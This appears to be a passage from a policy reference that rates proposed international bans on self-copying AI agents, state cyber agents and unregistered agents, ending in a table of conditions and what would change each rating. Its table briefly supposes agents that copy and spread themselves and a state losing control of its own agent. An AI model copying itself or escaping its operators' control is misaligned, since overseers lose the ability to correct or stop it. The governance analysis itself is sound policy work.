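This ban rates medium on its forum, the ITU. The ITU could set technical standards for the ban, but its standards are voluntary unless governments make them law. It can also host treaty negotiations, though its record is mixed. In 2012 the United States, Britain and dozens of other countries refused to sign its revised telecommunications treaty, partly because they feared more government control of the internet.

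The most likely failure is a lenient registry that accepts anyone, as some shipping registries do. The first visible sign would be a small country with far more registered agents than expected for the size of its economy, many of them sharing one address.

### The ratings

The ratings below are this reference's own judgement. Each cell gives the rating and a fact that would change it.

| Condition | Self-copying agents | State cyber agents | Unregistered agents |
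|---|---|---|---|
| Definability | **High.** Lower if experts could not agree when a different model counts as a copy | **Medium.** Higher if states agreed that each separate network is a target | **Medium.** Higher if the ban covered only agents that can spend money, rent computers or enter other people's systems |
| Shared interest | **Medium.** Higher if the United States and China stopped using self-spreading agents for espionage | **Low.** Higher if a major power lost control of its own agent and suffered the damage | **Medium.** Lower if governments used the registers to find their critics |
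| Verifiability | **Medium.** Lower if agents began spreading mainly through household devices | **Low.** Higher if a state could prove that a person had approved a target without revealing the target | **Medium.** Lower if unregistered agents could easily find banks and hosts to serve them |
| Someone to answer | **Medium.** Higher if states accepted responsibility for models published by their companies | **High.** Lower if states ran most of these agents through proxies | **Medium.** Higher if registries rejected shell companies and required insurance |
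| Forum | **Medium.** Higher if the General Assembly opened negotiations on Singapore's convention | **Low.** Higher if the United States and Russia accepted a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in 2028 and agreed to extend it to cyber operations | **Medium.** Higher if governments agreed to make the ITU's standards binding |
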